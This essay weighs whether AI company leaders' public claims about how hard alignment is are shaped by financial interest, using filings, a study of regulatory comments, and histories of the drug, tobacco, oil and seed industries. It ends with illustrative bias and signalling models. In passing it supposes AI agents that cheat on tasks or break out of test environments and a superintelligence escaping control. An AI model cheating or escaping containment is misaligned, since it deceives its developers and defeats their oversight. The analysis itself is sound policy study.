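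The dates are wrong, though. Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* reports that Huang made the first remark at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on Monday 14 September, in an appearance that President Trump interrupted by telephone. Trump had just attacked Amodei's call for a slower pace, which Amodei had published the Saturday before, so the event can't have taken place in August. News of the 0% figure came out about four days after Huang's remark, on 18 September.

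The two remarks are also compatible, because one is a rule about what to do and the other is a prediction. A driver can say that he would stop if his brakes failed and also that there is no chance of his dying on the trip. Huang had expressed both his rule and his confidence on 15 September, when he told companies to pause if a product was unsafe and otherwise to run as fast as they could. Business Today quotes him as saying in the same remarks, "The market forces are already there. We don't need any new laws."

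Dina makes a better point when he calls Huang's advice to go as fast as possible "irrespective of anyone else" the opposite of pacing. It is the opposite of the *coordinated* pacing that Amodei wants. But on 14 September Huang was already describing a pause as something each company could choose for its own reasons, so he hadn't reversed himself on that either.

Four days is too short for a useful test in any case. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the day of the summit because investors feared that spending on AI would slow, according to NDTV's *Hoax*, and Huang may have felt more pressure to sound confident afterwards. But his company stood to profit from fast AI development both before and after the summit, so a change in what he said can't show how that interest affects his statements.

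Huang's statements over a longer stretch of 2026 are more revealing. In January, he said that the pessimists were making "a lot of very sensible" points. In October, he said that AI was "completely in our control" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*). In the same interview, he said that people who expect AI to end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it" (Hindustan Times, *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*). Between January and October, Hugging Face was attacked, which should have made a neutral observer slightly more worried, if it had any effect. A slowdown also became a serious proposal over that period, and Huang's statements moved in the direction that suited Nvidia.

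This is mild evidence that interest affected what Huang said. He may just have been polite in January. He also made concessions as the year went on, and supported outside auditors in his interview with Ezra Klein (Dina 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He thought better containment and monitoring would have prevented the incidents. He attributed them to AI companies changing from laboratories into makers of products, for which safety matters more (Whiteside, *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*). Someone who sincerely believed this could see the attack on Hugging Face as a fault that engineers know how to fix. LeCun interpreted the attack in much the same way, though Nvidia is one of his investors.

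### One company in different settings

One test is to check whether Meta's and Nvidia's filings to investors warn about misaligned behaviour or loss of control, and to compare those filings with what Zuckerberg and Huang say in public. Executives risk very little by being overconfident in interviews, but in the United States a company with publicly traded shares must tell investors about the main risks to its business, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. If either company privately expected serious trouble with alignment, its lawyers would want a warning in the filings, even if its chief executive sounded optimistic in interviews.

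Companies tend strongly to list every risk in their filings, because they can be sued for leaving one out and adding one takes only a sentence. A general warning that AI systems may behave unexpectedly would therefore reveal almost nothing about what the company believes. It would be more revealing if a company warned that its own agents had left a test environment, or if it added loss of control to its list in a particular year.

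The absence of a warning would also be hard to interpret, since these filings are about harm to shareholders. If Meta thought that a misaligned agent might do $100 million of damage to strangers and that no court would make Meta pay for it, the company could leave that risk out of its filing without misleading investors.

A better comparison is with a developer's safety framework, in which the developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and promises what it will do if it finds them. A developer that thought loss of control was a fantasy would have little reason to promise tests for it, because the tests take staff and a bad result could delay a product. If Meta's or Nvidia's framework treated loss of control as a serious possibility while its chief executive dismissed it, that would be fairly good evidence that interest shapes his public remarks. If the framework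 left it out and gave a technical reason, that would suggest the chief executive means what he says.

The state laws on catastrophic risk now require large developers to publish such plans, so a framework that a company wrote before it had to is better evidence of its beliefs than one it wrote afterwards. Nvidia's own framework could also contain little about the models that its customers train on its chips, which are the models most people worry about.

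Another test is to compare what companies say with what they fund. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*, a Bloomberg report from October 2026, reports Huang's view that the current level of concern about AI isn't warranted. It also reports that Nvidia is giving $250 million over five years to British research on AI safety, including ways to control AI agents. At first sight, the company is paying to solve a problem that its chief executive thinks people exaggerate.

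But these also fit together fairly well. Huang compares AI with air travel, where companies spend a lot on safety and passengers needn't be afraid. The gift consists of time on advanced computers, which Nvidia can provide more cheaply than most donors and which makes researchers familiar with its products. During the same tour of Europe he promised $2 billion of new investment there, eight times the value of the gift. He also told Bloomberg that AI should monitor other AI, and concluded, "So we should accelerate AI technology." Monitoring by AI may be the best safeguard available, but it is also the one that sells the most chips. Keeping Huang's promise to stop supplying a customer who built unsafe AI would cost Nvidia more, but he called the case "a hypothetical" and did not say what would count as unsafe.

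Meta's delay of its Muse agent matches what Zuckerberg says about alignment more closely. A delay costs revenue, so it is stronger evidence that the company takes the problem seriously than a speech would be. But it isn't independent evidence, because Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that the industry needs no coordinated slowdown.

Tone can change with the setting for reasons unrelated to candour. In August 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune (2025), in a statement aimed at Amodei, that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe. Five months later Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wouldn't commit to the same charge on a podcast. People hedge more in conversation than press officers do in prepared statements, so the difference doesn't show that Nvidia had changed its mind. The same problem arises when comparing a chief executive's improvised interview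 answers with legal documents written by his company's lawyers.

### How well businesses support what they tell regulators

The comparisons so far depend on a few famous men, but Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied hundreds of organisations in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. US federal agencies invite written comments from the public when they plan a rule or want information. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 such requests about AI from 10 agencies, and kept 2,664 after dropping short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. They then used an AI model to extract the sources that commenters cited. On a hand-marked test set, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type.

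Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length. They also adjusted for some organisations commenting often and some requests attracting more citations than others. The last column of the table shows their ratios multiplied by about four, the number of sources they estimate for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Citations at typical length |
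|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

Businesses also used weaker sources. They cited 83% fewer research articles than websites, while universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses act as "issue advocates", who rely on their own standing and experience to support a particular policy.

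That fits the idea that organisations with money at stake support their claims less well, but the trade associations' comments don't. Trade associations usually represent businesses and share their interests, yet they cited two-thirds more sources than businesses did, including over twice as many government sources and over three times as many legal ones. Who writes the comment probably matters more than financial interest. A trade association employs people whose job is to write to agencies, while a company may simply describe its own experience.

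The findings on self-citation count more directly against the incentive explanation. About half of business comments cited the business's own material, a share that didn't differ reliably from that of other groups. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others do, as earlier research on public health had found. Only 38 commenters, from universities and civil society as well as industry, produced 55% of all self-citations. The method may slightly undercount self-citation by businesses, because it recognises an organisation's own work more easily in research articles than on websites, and businesses mostly cite websites.

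Neither finding is about alignment. Tran and colleagues counted sources but did not check whether they supported the claims, so a comment could cite ten sources and misrepresent all of them. They also put every business in one group, from Anthropic and OpenAI to companies that merely use AI, and did not separate those that want rules from those that oppose them. The study can show that businesses as a whole cite few sources in their comments, but not whether Meta plays down alignment difficulty or Anthropic exaggerates it.

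For a sharper test, researchers could pick out every claim in the same comments about how controllable AI is, record whether the commenter opposed binding rules, and check the claim against the source cited for it. If opponents understated the difficulty of controlling AI no more often than supporters overstated it, there would be much less reason to suspect opponents in particular.

### Surveys, and who chooses to work where

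Chief executives speak for their companies, and most people who build AI never give interviews. Researchers could survey them anonymously about how hard alignment is, and compare the answers of those who work for AI developers with those at universities. Staff at AI developers wouldn't have to fear annoying their employer, but they would still want to think well of their own work, and many own company shares, so a gap between the two groups might still reflect interest.

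The way a survey groups its respondents can hide differences between developers. Suppose that 60% of staff at safety-focused labs think alignment is very hard, against 30% at other developers and 45% at universities. If the two kinds of developer supply equal numbers of answers, 45% of industry respondents hold that view, the same as academics. A survey that reported only "industry" and "academia" would find no difference, even though answers varied widely by employer. To test claims about developers who oppose regulation, a survey has to report results by employer, or at least group employers by what they want from lawmakers.

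A test's questions also have to be about alignment difficulty. A researcher who says that human-level AI is 40 years away may not be worried about the danger, even if they think alignment is extremely hard. LeCun's early statements mix timing with difficulty, since he often argued that there was no hurry because the machines were still so weak.

If a good survey did find that staff at developers without a safety mission think alignment is easier, the most obvious rival explanation would be that people choose employers who share their views. For example, if half of 1,000 researchers were worried that alignment is very hard, and 20% of them joined such developers compared with 40% of the unworried half, the developers would have 100 worried staff and 200 unworried ones. The worried would make up 33% of the developers' staff and 57% of the researchers who went elsewhere. This gap of 24 percentage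 points would exist even though no one's job had changed their views.

People do change jobs for such reasons. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and in September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". If everyone who fears the end of civilisation followed Huang's advice to stop working on AI, only people without that fear would remain in the industry. A survey of them would show great confidence about alignment, but that would not be evidence that alignment is easy.

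Staff at AI developers may also know more than outsiders, since they see models before release and read unpublished test results. If that knowledge is why they worry less, outside researchers given the same access should come to worry less too. If access makes those researchers worry more, the knowledge can't explain the staff's confidence.

The best way to separate these explanations is to survey the same people more than once. A study could survey researchers before they start a job at Meta and again two years later, along with similar researchers who turned down the same job. If those who joined grew more confident that alignment is easy and the others did not, the likely cause would be interest or inside knowledge. If the two groups differed from the start and their views did not change, that would count against the incentive explanation and in favour of selection. LeCun's career is a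 rough version of this test with one participant, and his views have mostly not changed.

Selection would clear individual scientists of bending their opinions to suit their pay, but it would do less to clear the companies. A developer chooses which of its scientists to promote and which to put in front of journalists and senators, and it can find someone who sincerely holds almost any view. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, seven as its chief AI scientist. He seems to have believed everything he said about existential risk, and Meta could benefit from his statements without changing his mind.

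## What other industries show about interested denials of risk

Researchers have spent decades studying how money affects what drug, tobacco, oil and seed companies claim about their products. These studies give a rough idea of how much financial interest might distort claims about AI. The best-known cases are scandals, though, and anyone who looks only at those will expect every reassurance to be false.

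### Drug trials

Drug research offers the best numbers because manufacturers and independent funders often test similar products in similar ways. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 27% more common in company-sponsored studies.

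| Outcome | Ratio, company-sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Suppose that 50 out of 100 independent studies find that a drug works. At 1.27 times that rate, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would find the same. Even if the sponsors' interest explained the whole gap, 50 of those 64 would have been favourable anyway, so someone who dismissed every favourable company result as biased would be wrong nearly four times out of five.

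Financial interest may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to test the drugs they already expect to succeed. But Cochrane concludes that sponsorship biases the studies in ways that the standard checks on a trial's methods don't detect. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of those checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting the drug.

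Some of the bias seems to enter when researchers interpret their results. The last row of the table suggests this, as does *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which examined animal studies of a common type of heart drug. The studies without industry funding found larger benefits, yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies favoured the drug in their conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. Chance could just about explain that gap. A chief executive's interview is almost entirely interpretation, and no trial protocol constrains it, so self-interest could easily distort it more than it distorts a drug study.

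These figures are least informative about harm, which is what the question of alignment difficulty concerns. The range in the second row runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so company-sponsored studies might be anywhere from a third less likely than others to report reassuring results on harms to nearly three times as likely. Even in the industry they have studied most, researchers can't say with any confidence how much self-interest distorts claims about safety.

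More recent figures don't settle this either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry alone funded and 80% of those it funded in part. The comparison included no trials without industry funding.

### Tobacco

Companies' comments to regulators are a closer parallel to what AI developers tell lawmakers. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to regulate e-cigarettes and asked for comments on limiting flavours, among other things. In *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017) examined the evidence in key comments on both sides. Commenters who opposed the rules leaned more heavily on work that had not gone through peer review, and on sources with conflicts of interest. This is a sharper test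 than the one Tran and colleagues ran on AI comments, because it sorts comments by what the writer wanted.

*Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* compared 21 industry submissions to a New Zealand consultation on e-cigarettes with 36 from health organisations. Peer-reviewed work made up 37% of the sources cited by industry and 64% of those cited by health organisations. Sources connected to the tobacco industry made up 15.5% and 4.3%, respectively. But 11 of the 18 tobacco-connected sources that industry cited were peer reviewed, so a conflict of interest didn't always come with poor publication standards.

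In Britain, international tobacco companies cited 74 sources when the government consulted on standardised cigarette packaging. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* found that 35 of them had financial ties to the industry and 38 did not. But 32 of the 35 concerned packaging, compared with only 9 of the 38. None of the 35 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

People can cite weak sources for a true claim, so these studies can't show that the companies were wrong, let alone that they knew it. The evidence on cigarettes is much better, because lawsuits forced companies to release their internal papers. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, describe what researchers found in them. Tobacco companies had known for decades that their products were addictive and caused cancer, and denied both. They put lawyers in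 charge of some research so that they could hide the findings, and paid for other research, some of it technically sound, to draw attention to causes of cancer and heart disease other than smoking.

Gilmore and colleagues cite one of the papers, a 1989 planning document written for a major UK-based company, which shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing didn't work. The companies promoted the agreements anyway, partly to head off binding rules.

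In 2000, Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018). In 2006 a US judge ordered tobacco companies to publish corrections on five subjects, including addiction and second-hand smoke. After years of appeals, the corrections reached prime-time television and major newspapers in November 2017 (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*).

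### Oil

ExxonMobil's scientists made numerical forecasts, so outsiders can measure how much the company knew. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's staff. They found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared each with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on how they were counted. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

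The company's leaders told the public something else. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. An Exxon projection from 1982 had implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 than at 450.

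In an internal memo from 1988, Exxon described its public strategy as "emphasize the uncertainty". Supran and colleagues checked whether the company's own scientists had been that uncertain about global warming. The scientists' projections had a margin of error of ±21%, not much wider than the ±16% of independent researchers, and narrow enough to rule out the possibility that people were causing no warming.

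Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns to sell shares in them. That is a good reason to be careful with their account of Exxon's motives, but it matters less for the projections, which anyone can compare with the temperature record. Exxon didn't keep all of its science secret, since five of the twelve documents containing projections were published papers. Raymond may have sincerely distrusted his own scientists, but given what his company's projections showed, he was still playing down the risk.

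### Genetically engineered crops

Seed companies also had a strong financial reason to reassure the public, and their assurances that engineered crops are safe to eat have held up so far. The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale posed different risks to human health than conventionally bred ones. The committee behind the report reviewed almost 900 studies, according to *GMO foods pose greater risk to agriculture than human health, experts say* (Bonessi, 2016).

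The committee did not claim that the crops were perfectly safe. The National Academies explain that researchers can say fairly precisely whether a food is likely to make someone ill tomorrow, but can say much less about whether eating it for many years would shorten a life by a year or two. This limit applies equally to ordinary and engineered food.

Regulators could judge each engineered crop by comparing it with its conventional counterpart. Potatoes naturally contain toxins, for example, so a regulator can check whether an engineered potato contains more of them than existing varieties. Conventional breeding can go wrong too. In the 1980s the authorities banned a conventionally bred Swedish potato because it contained too much of one group of toxins.

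Conflicts of interest seem to have biased research on these crops as well. Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, examined 672 papers on crops engineered to produce their own insecticide. The papers covered how well the crops work and how long the protection lasts, not whether they are safe to eat. Forty per cent had conflicts of interest, and those papers reached conclusions that suited the seed companies 50% more often than the rest. That association is stronger than the one Lundh and colleagues found for drugs, yet the seed industry's main claim about food safety survived a thorough review. Bonessi reports that the committee did find major agricultural problems with the crops, involving resistance to pesticides and herbicides.

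Six of the committee's 20 members also had financial conflicts that the report did not disclose, according to *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017). Schwab himself worked for Food & Water Watch, a campaign group. But the reassuring evidence didn't depend on those six people or on company money. *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* cites a count in which at least 406 of 698 reports on engineered food and animal feed had no financial or professional conflict. It also examined 35 studies that people usually cite as evidence of harm. All 35 declared no competing interests, but three had support from a group whose funder backed campaigns against the crops.

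Someone who judged the seed companies only by their motive, by analogy with the tobacco companies, would have been wrong about food safety. Studies by outside researchers showed that the two cases differed.

### How well the comparison fits AI developers

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares AI companies to tobacco and oil companies. He argues that people whose careers, reputations and shares depend on building AI without restrictions find it very hard to accept that it might be unsafe and need regulation. This is plausible, but it describes self-deception, whereas the tobacco companies deceived others. Yampolskiy writes that oil companies rejected the public's concerns "despite knowing better", but a motive alone can't show that someone knew better. He also attributes some scepticism to unfamiliarity with the research and exposure to weak versions of the arguments, and he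 calls the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings".

Other scholars, whose work Tran and colleagues summarise, see a resemblance in how AI companies influence research through their control of data and computing power and their funding of academics and conferences. But any rich AI company can do these things, including one that wants strict rules.

Showing that a company knew better requires evidence from its own files. Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the black-box problem was solved was as wrong as anything Raymond said about climate models, but the evidence against it was public. To show that Meta or Nvidia had behaved as Exxon did, a critic would need something like a report in which the company's own researchers told managers that alignment was going badly, written before the chief executive told the public otherwise.

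A lack of such documents wouldn't clear the companies, because internal documents can take decades to become public. Exxon's scientists were warning its managers about global warming by 1977, but journalists didn't uncover the memos until 2015. The first research based on the tobacco industry's internal papers appeared in 1995, 33 years after British doctors published a major report on smoking. Most of today's AI developers have been selling powerful models for only a few years.

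The 1989 tobacco document is a useful guide to what would count as evidence of dishonesty. The tobacco companies' support for voluntary agreements was dishonest because they knew the agreements would fail. Zuckerberg also prefers voluntary measures, such as inviting outside evaluators, to a coordinated slowdown. That preference doesn't by itself prove he is dishonest, because he may expect the measures to work.

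The comparison with tobacco works best for claims about models that already exist. A developer can test its agents thousands of times and learn how often they cheat or break out of a closed environment. If its agents cheated on 8% of tasks and it told customers that cheating was almost unheard of, it would be hiding a measured harm, much as tobacco companies did, and a leaked test report could prove it.

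Claims about future systems are different, and Yampolskiy partly concedes this. He calls it "pure denialism" to deny that existing systems carry risks, but accepts "skepticism" as a reasonable name for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. If a worried researcher at Meta wrote a memo predicting that superintelligence would escape human control, the memo would be evidence of what she believed, and perhaps of what her managers had heard, but not that she was right.

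Exxon's scientists were also making forecasts, but they were predicting a single quantity with fairly simple models of how the planet gains and loses heat, and temperatures then rose slowly enough for people to check the predictions. Engineers have no comparable model of how alignment difficulty changes as AI systems become more capable. They also lack the baseline that crop regulators have. Regulators can compare an engineered potato with an ordinary one, but today's chatbots may be a poor guide to a system that can outthink its developers.

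Yampolskiy argues that waiting for better data could be far more dangerous with AI than with climate change. He compares a sudden leap to superintelligence with the planet warming by 100 degrees in a week instead of a few degrees in a century. If such a leap is possible, that is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence of whether the people who doubt it are sincere.

Exxon's leaders misled the public by claiming more uncertainty than their scientists had found. A developer who says today that nobody knows how hard it will be to align superintelligence is telling the truth, even if it suits the developer to say so. The most doubtful statements by opponents of AI regulation, such as Casado's claim about the black box and Huang's figure of 0%, instead expressed more certainty than anyone had, and critics could point that out without leaked documents.

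## What a comparison of two interested groups can show

Temperature records let outsiders check what Exxon's leaders had said, but nobody has a comparable measure of alignment difficulty. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's claims with Meta's, but both companies have something to gain. The comparison can still teach us something, though how much depends on the direction and size of each company's bias.

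### Whether the incentives mirror each other

If the two groups had equal and opposite incentives, a reader could split the difference between them. Safety-focused labs do gain something when people accept claim A, that alignment needs special effort. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), talk of existential risk benefits technology companies by making their products sound powerful, helping them recruit, attracting investment and giving their executives more influence over the rules. It can also draw attention away from more immediate problems such as copyright and surveillance.

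Most of these gains come from AI seeming powerful, not from alignment seeming hard. An investor who likes to hear that AI will transform the economy would also like to hear that the developer can control it. The list also covers technology companies in general. Meta's advertising business relies on users' data, so distracting people from surveillance should benefit Meta at least as much as Anthropic, yet Zuckerberg doesn't warn about extinction. Bristow and colleagues don't measure the benefits they list, and Meta's behaviour suggests that for some companies these benefits are small or outweighed by other interests.

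The gains that depend on alignment being hard are narrower. Anthropic gets a reason to exist, staff who share its fears, and perhaps rules that burden open-weight rivals more than they burden it.

But a safety-focused lab also gains when people accept claim B, that developers can solve alignment while they go on building. If the public became convinced that nobody could solve it, lawmakers would have good reason to stop Anthropic along with everyone else, and its investors would lose their money. Such a lab therefore benefits most when people think alignment is hard enough to need a careful developer, but not so hard that a careful developer would fail. On a scale where 0 means trivial and 10 means impossible, the public belief most useful to the lab might be about 6. For a developer that opposes regulation, it is probably close to 0, though fear of lawsuits and disappointed customers may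 raise it a little.

An opponent of regulation has a reason to push the public's estimate of alignment difficulty down, almost regardless of the true difficulty. A safety-focused lab has a reason to push the estimate up if the true difficulty is 3, but down if it is 9.

Sam Altman's record fits this mixed picture. In February 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, he said that he didn't expect extinction and that the future would be great. In November 2026, his memo with Greg Brockman was again about people losing control. These changes are hard to explain if OpenAI always profits from fear or always profits from reassurance. Altman may also have changed his mind as the technology changed.

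On claim A, the two groups lean in different directions, at least if alignment is no harder than the labs would like people to think. On claim B, both lean towards the view that developers can keep building. Rival estate agents will disagree about which house a customer should buy but agree that it's a good time to buy. Similarly, when Amodei and Zuckerberg both imply that developers can solve alignment as they build, their agreement is weak confirmation because both have an interest in continuing to build.

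### Two reports and one unknown truth

A simple model shows how little the gap between the two groups reveals. It is an illustration with invented numbers, since no developer has rated alignment difficulty on a scale. Suppose that what each group reports in public is the true difficulty plus a bias:

report = true difficulty + bias

A positive bias means that the group overstates the difficulty, and a negative bias means that it understates it. Say the safety-focused labs report 6 out of 10 and the other developers report 2. Subtracting one report from the other gives:

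6 − 2 = (true difficulty + labs' bias) − (true difficulty + others' bias)

4 = labs' bias − others' bias

The true difficulty cancels out, so the gap measures the difference between the two biases. It would be 4 whether the true difficulty was 1 or 9.

The comparison argument gets from this gap to a conclusion by assuming that the other developers have no bias. In that case the true difficulty is 2 and the labs overstate it by 4. Other assumptions fit the same two reports equally well:

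| Assumed bias of the other developers | True difficulty | Bias of the safety-focused labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +4 |
| −1 | 3 | +3 |
| −3 | 5 | +1 |
| −4 | 6 | 0 |
| −7 | 9 | −3 |

If the other developers have a bias of −3, the labs overstate the difficulty by only 1. In the last row, the labs know alignment is close to impossible and would rather the public thought it was merely hard. Taking the midpoint, 4, would be right only if the biases were +2 and −2, and nothing about the two kinds of business suggests that their biases are the same size.

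Someone who knows only the direction of the biases can still set some limits:

- If the labs overstate the difficulty and the others understate it, the truth lies between 2 and 6.
- If both understate it, the truth is at least 6.
- If the others understate it and the labs could lean either way, the truth is at least 2.

Safety-focused labs have reasons both to overstate and to understate the difficulty of alignment, so only the last of these limits seems safe to rely on. If Meta has a reason to understate the difficulty, its view is the lowest answer worth considering, not the neutral one that the comparison argument takes it to be.

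Even that limit is a soft one, because people also make honest mistakes. A fuller version of the model would be:

report = true difficulty + bias + honest error

A chief executive who knows little about alignment research might honestly think alignment is harder than it is, and then slightly understate his belief. If the true difficulty is 1, his honest error is +2 and his bias is −1, he will report 2, and the true difficulty will be below the supposed minimum. Honest errors needn't average out within a company, since people tend to join employers who already share their views. So part of the gap of 4 could be sincere disagreement, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

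The comparison is better at showing how the groups' views change than what those views are. If each group's bias stays the same, it cancels out when we compare the group's earlier and later statements. Suppose that after the attack on Hugging Face, the labs' rating of alignment difficulty had risen from 6 to 7 and the other developers' from 2 to 3. We could then infer that the attack had made both groups think alignment was about one point harder, without knowing how biased either group was.

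The biases probably did not stay the same, because Nvidia had more to lose from public fear once a slowdown became a serious proposal. Growing biases would explain why Huang and Amodei disagreed more as 2026 went on. But two sincere people might also have disagreed more if one blamed the attack on a badly built sandbox and the other saw it as a sign of something worse to come.

### What a reassurance or an admission is worth

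Some statements from an interested speaker are much more informative than others. This can be measured with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim in question is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false.

Suppose an opponent of regulation would say that alignment is easy with probability 0.95 if it really were easy, and with probability 0.80 if it were hard. These figures are also invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. For a listener who starts out 50% confident that alignment is easy, Bayes' rule gives:

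0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

Suppose there are 200 possible worlds, and alignment is easy in 100 of them and hard in the other 100. The listener would hear the reassurance in 95 of the easy worlds and 80 of the hard ones. When she hears it, she knows only that she is in one of those 175 worlds, and alignment is easy in 95 of them.

The same two probabilities make an admission informative. If the developer always either calls alignment easy or admits that it is hard, she would hear the admission in 5 of the easy worlds and 20 of the hard ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her confidence that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 80%. The admission changes her confidence much more than the reassurance does because she was much less likely to hear it.

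Real admissions rarely go so clearly against the speaker's interest. The September warning about loss of control by Meta's Alexandr Wang also suited Meta's strategy. Perhaps he would have given it in 40 of the 100 hard worlds and 25 of the easy ones. The ratio would then be 1.6, and the listener's confidence that alignment is hard would rise only to 62%. His November appeal to the whole industry was less convenient for Meta and deserves a higher ratio, although nobody can say exactly how high. Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people who say publicly that the other side is right about something. They encourage this because it makes it easier to bridge divides between hostile camps, but it also gives everyone else better evidence.

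Listeners should discount warnings in the same way. If Anthropic would call alignment hard with probability 0.95 when it is hard and 0.80 when it is easy, its warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in the other direction. A listener who hears both Anthropic's warning and Nvidia's reassurance ends up back at 50%. So when the two companies disagree about claim A and each says what we would expect given its interests, a neutral listener should hardly change her mind.

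Agreement about claim B is little better as evidence. Suppose any builder has a 0.98 probability of saying it can solve alignment if that is true, and 0.95 if it is false. Two such assurances, even if the companies gave them independently, would raise her confidence in the claim from 50% to about 52%.

She also shouldn't treat repeated interviews with the same executive as independent evidence. Once she knows that he called alignment easy on Monday, she should expect him to say so again on Tuesday whether or not it is true. The later interviews add almost nothing unless he offers new evidence in them. If she applied the ratio of 1.2 to each of ten interviews anyway, she would mistakenly become about 85% confident that alignment is easy.

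### When talk is free

Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from people who want to influence her. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most models of this are of two kinds. In one, informants can withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, they can say whatever they like, as a chief executive more or less can in an interview.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed free talk with a single speaker. The speaker knows the truth and wants a somewhat different decision from the one that would be best for the listener, who decides after hearing him. They proved that in equilibrium, when neither person could do better by changing only their own behaviour, the speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

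Suppose a developer wants the public to act as if alignment were one point easier than it is on the scale from 0 to 10 and, for simplicity, that the public starts out thinking every value equally likely. If people believed exact figures, the developer would report 7 when the true value was 8. People would learn to add a point, so the developer would report 6, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

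The developer can still be believed if it makes a vaguer claim, saying only that the difficulty is "below 7" or "above 7". People who hear "below 7" act as if the difficulty were 3.5, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above 7" act as if it were 8.5. If the truth is 9, the developer wants them to act on 8, which is nearer to 8.5 than to 3.5, so it honestly says "above 7". If the truth is 4, it wants them to act on 3, so it honestly says "below 7". If the truth is exactly 7, it wants them to act on 6, which is 2.5 points from either answer, so it has no reason to prefer one. This is why the dividing line has to be at 7 rather than in the middle of the scale.

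"Bias" here means the distance between what the developer wants people to do and what would be best for them, not how far its words depart from the truth. As that distance grows, people learn less. At 2 points, the dividing line moves up to 9. At 2.5, it reaches the end of the scale, and people learn nothing from what the developer says. A company that wanted everyone to think alignment was trivial, whatever the truth, would have a bias far above 2.5.

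*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), an early version of an article published in 2001, asks whether a second adviser helps. In the model, two advisers know the truth exactly, and the second speaks after hearing the first. Krishna and Morgan proved that the two advisers together never reveal everything.

If both advisers lean in the same direction, the listener gains nothing by consulting the more biased one in addition to the other, and she may even lose. In an example from Krishna and Morgan, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, one adviser pushes her upwards by 0.25 points and the other by about 1.1. In the outcome they describe, she can tell only whether the truth lies below about 0.06, between there and 1.2, between 1.2 and 3.4, or above 3.4, and the last range covers two-thirds of the scale. Sobel and Crawford's method shows that the less biased adviser alone could give her dividing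 lines at 1, 3 and 6, which would be far more useful. On claim B, where Amodei and Zuckerberg lean the same way, she would therefore do at least as well to listen only to the less biased of them, if she knew which one that was.

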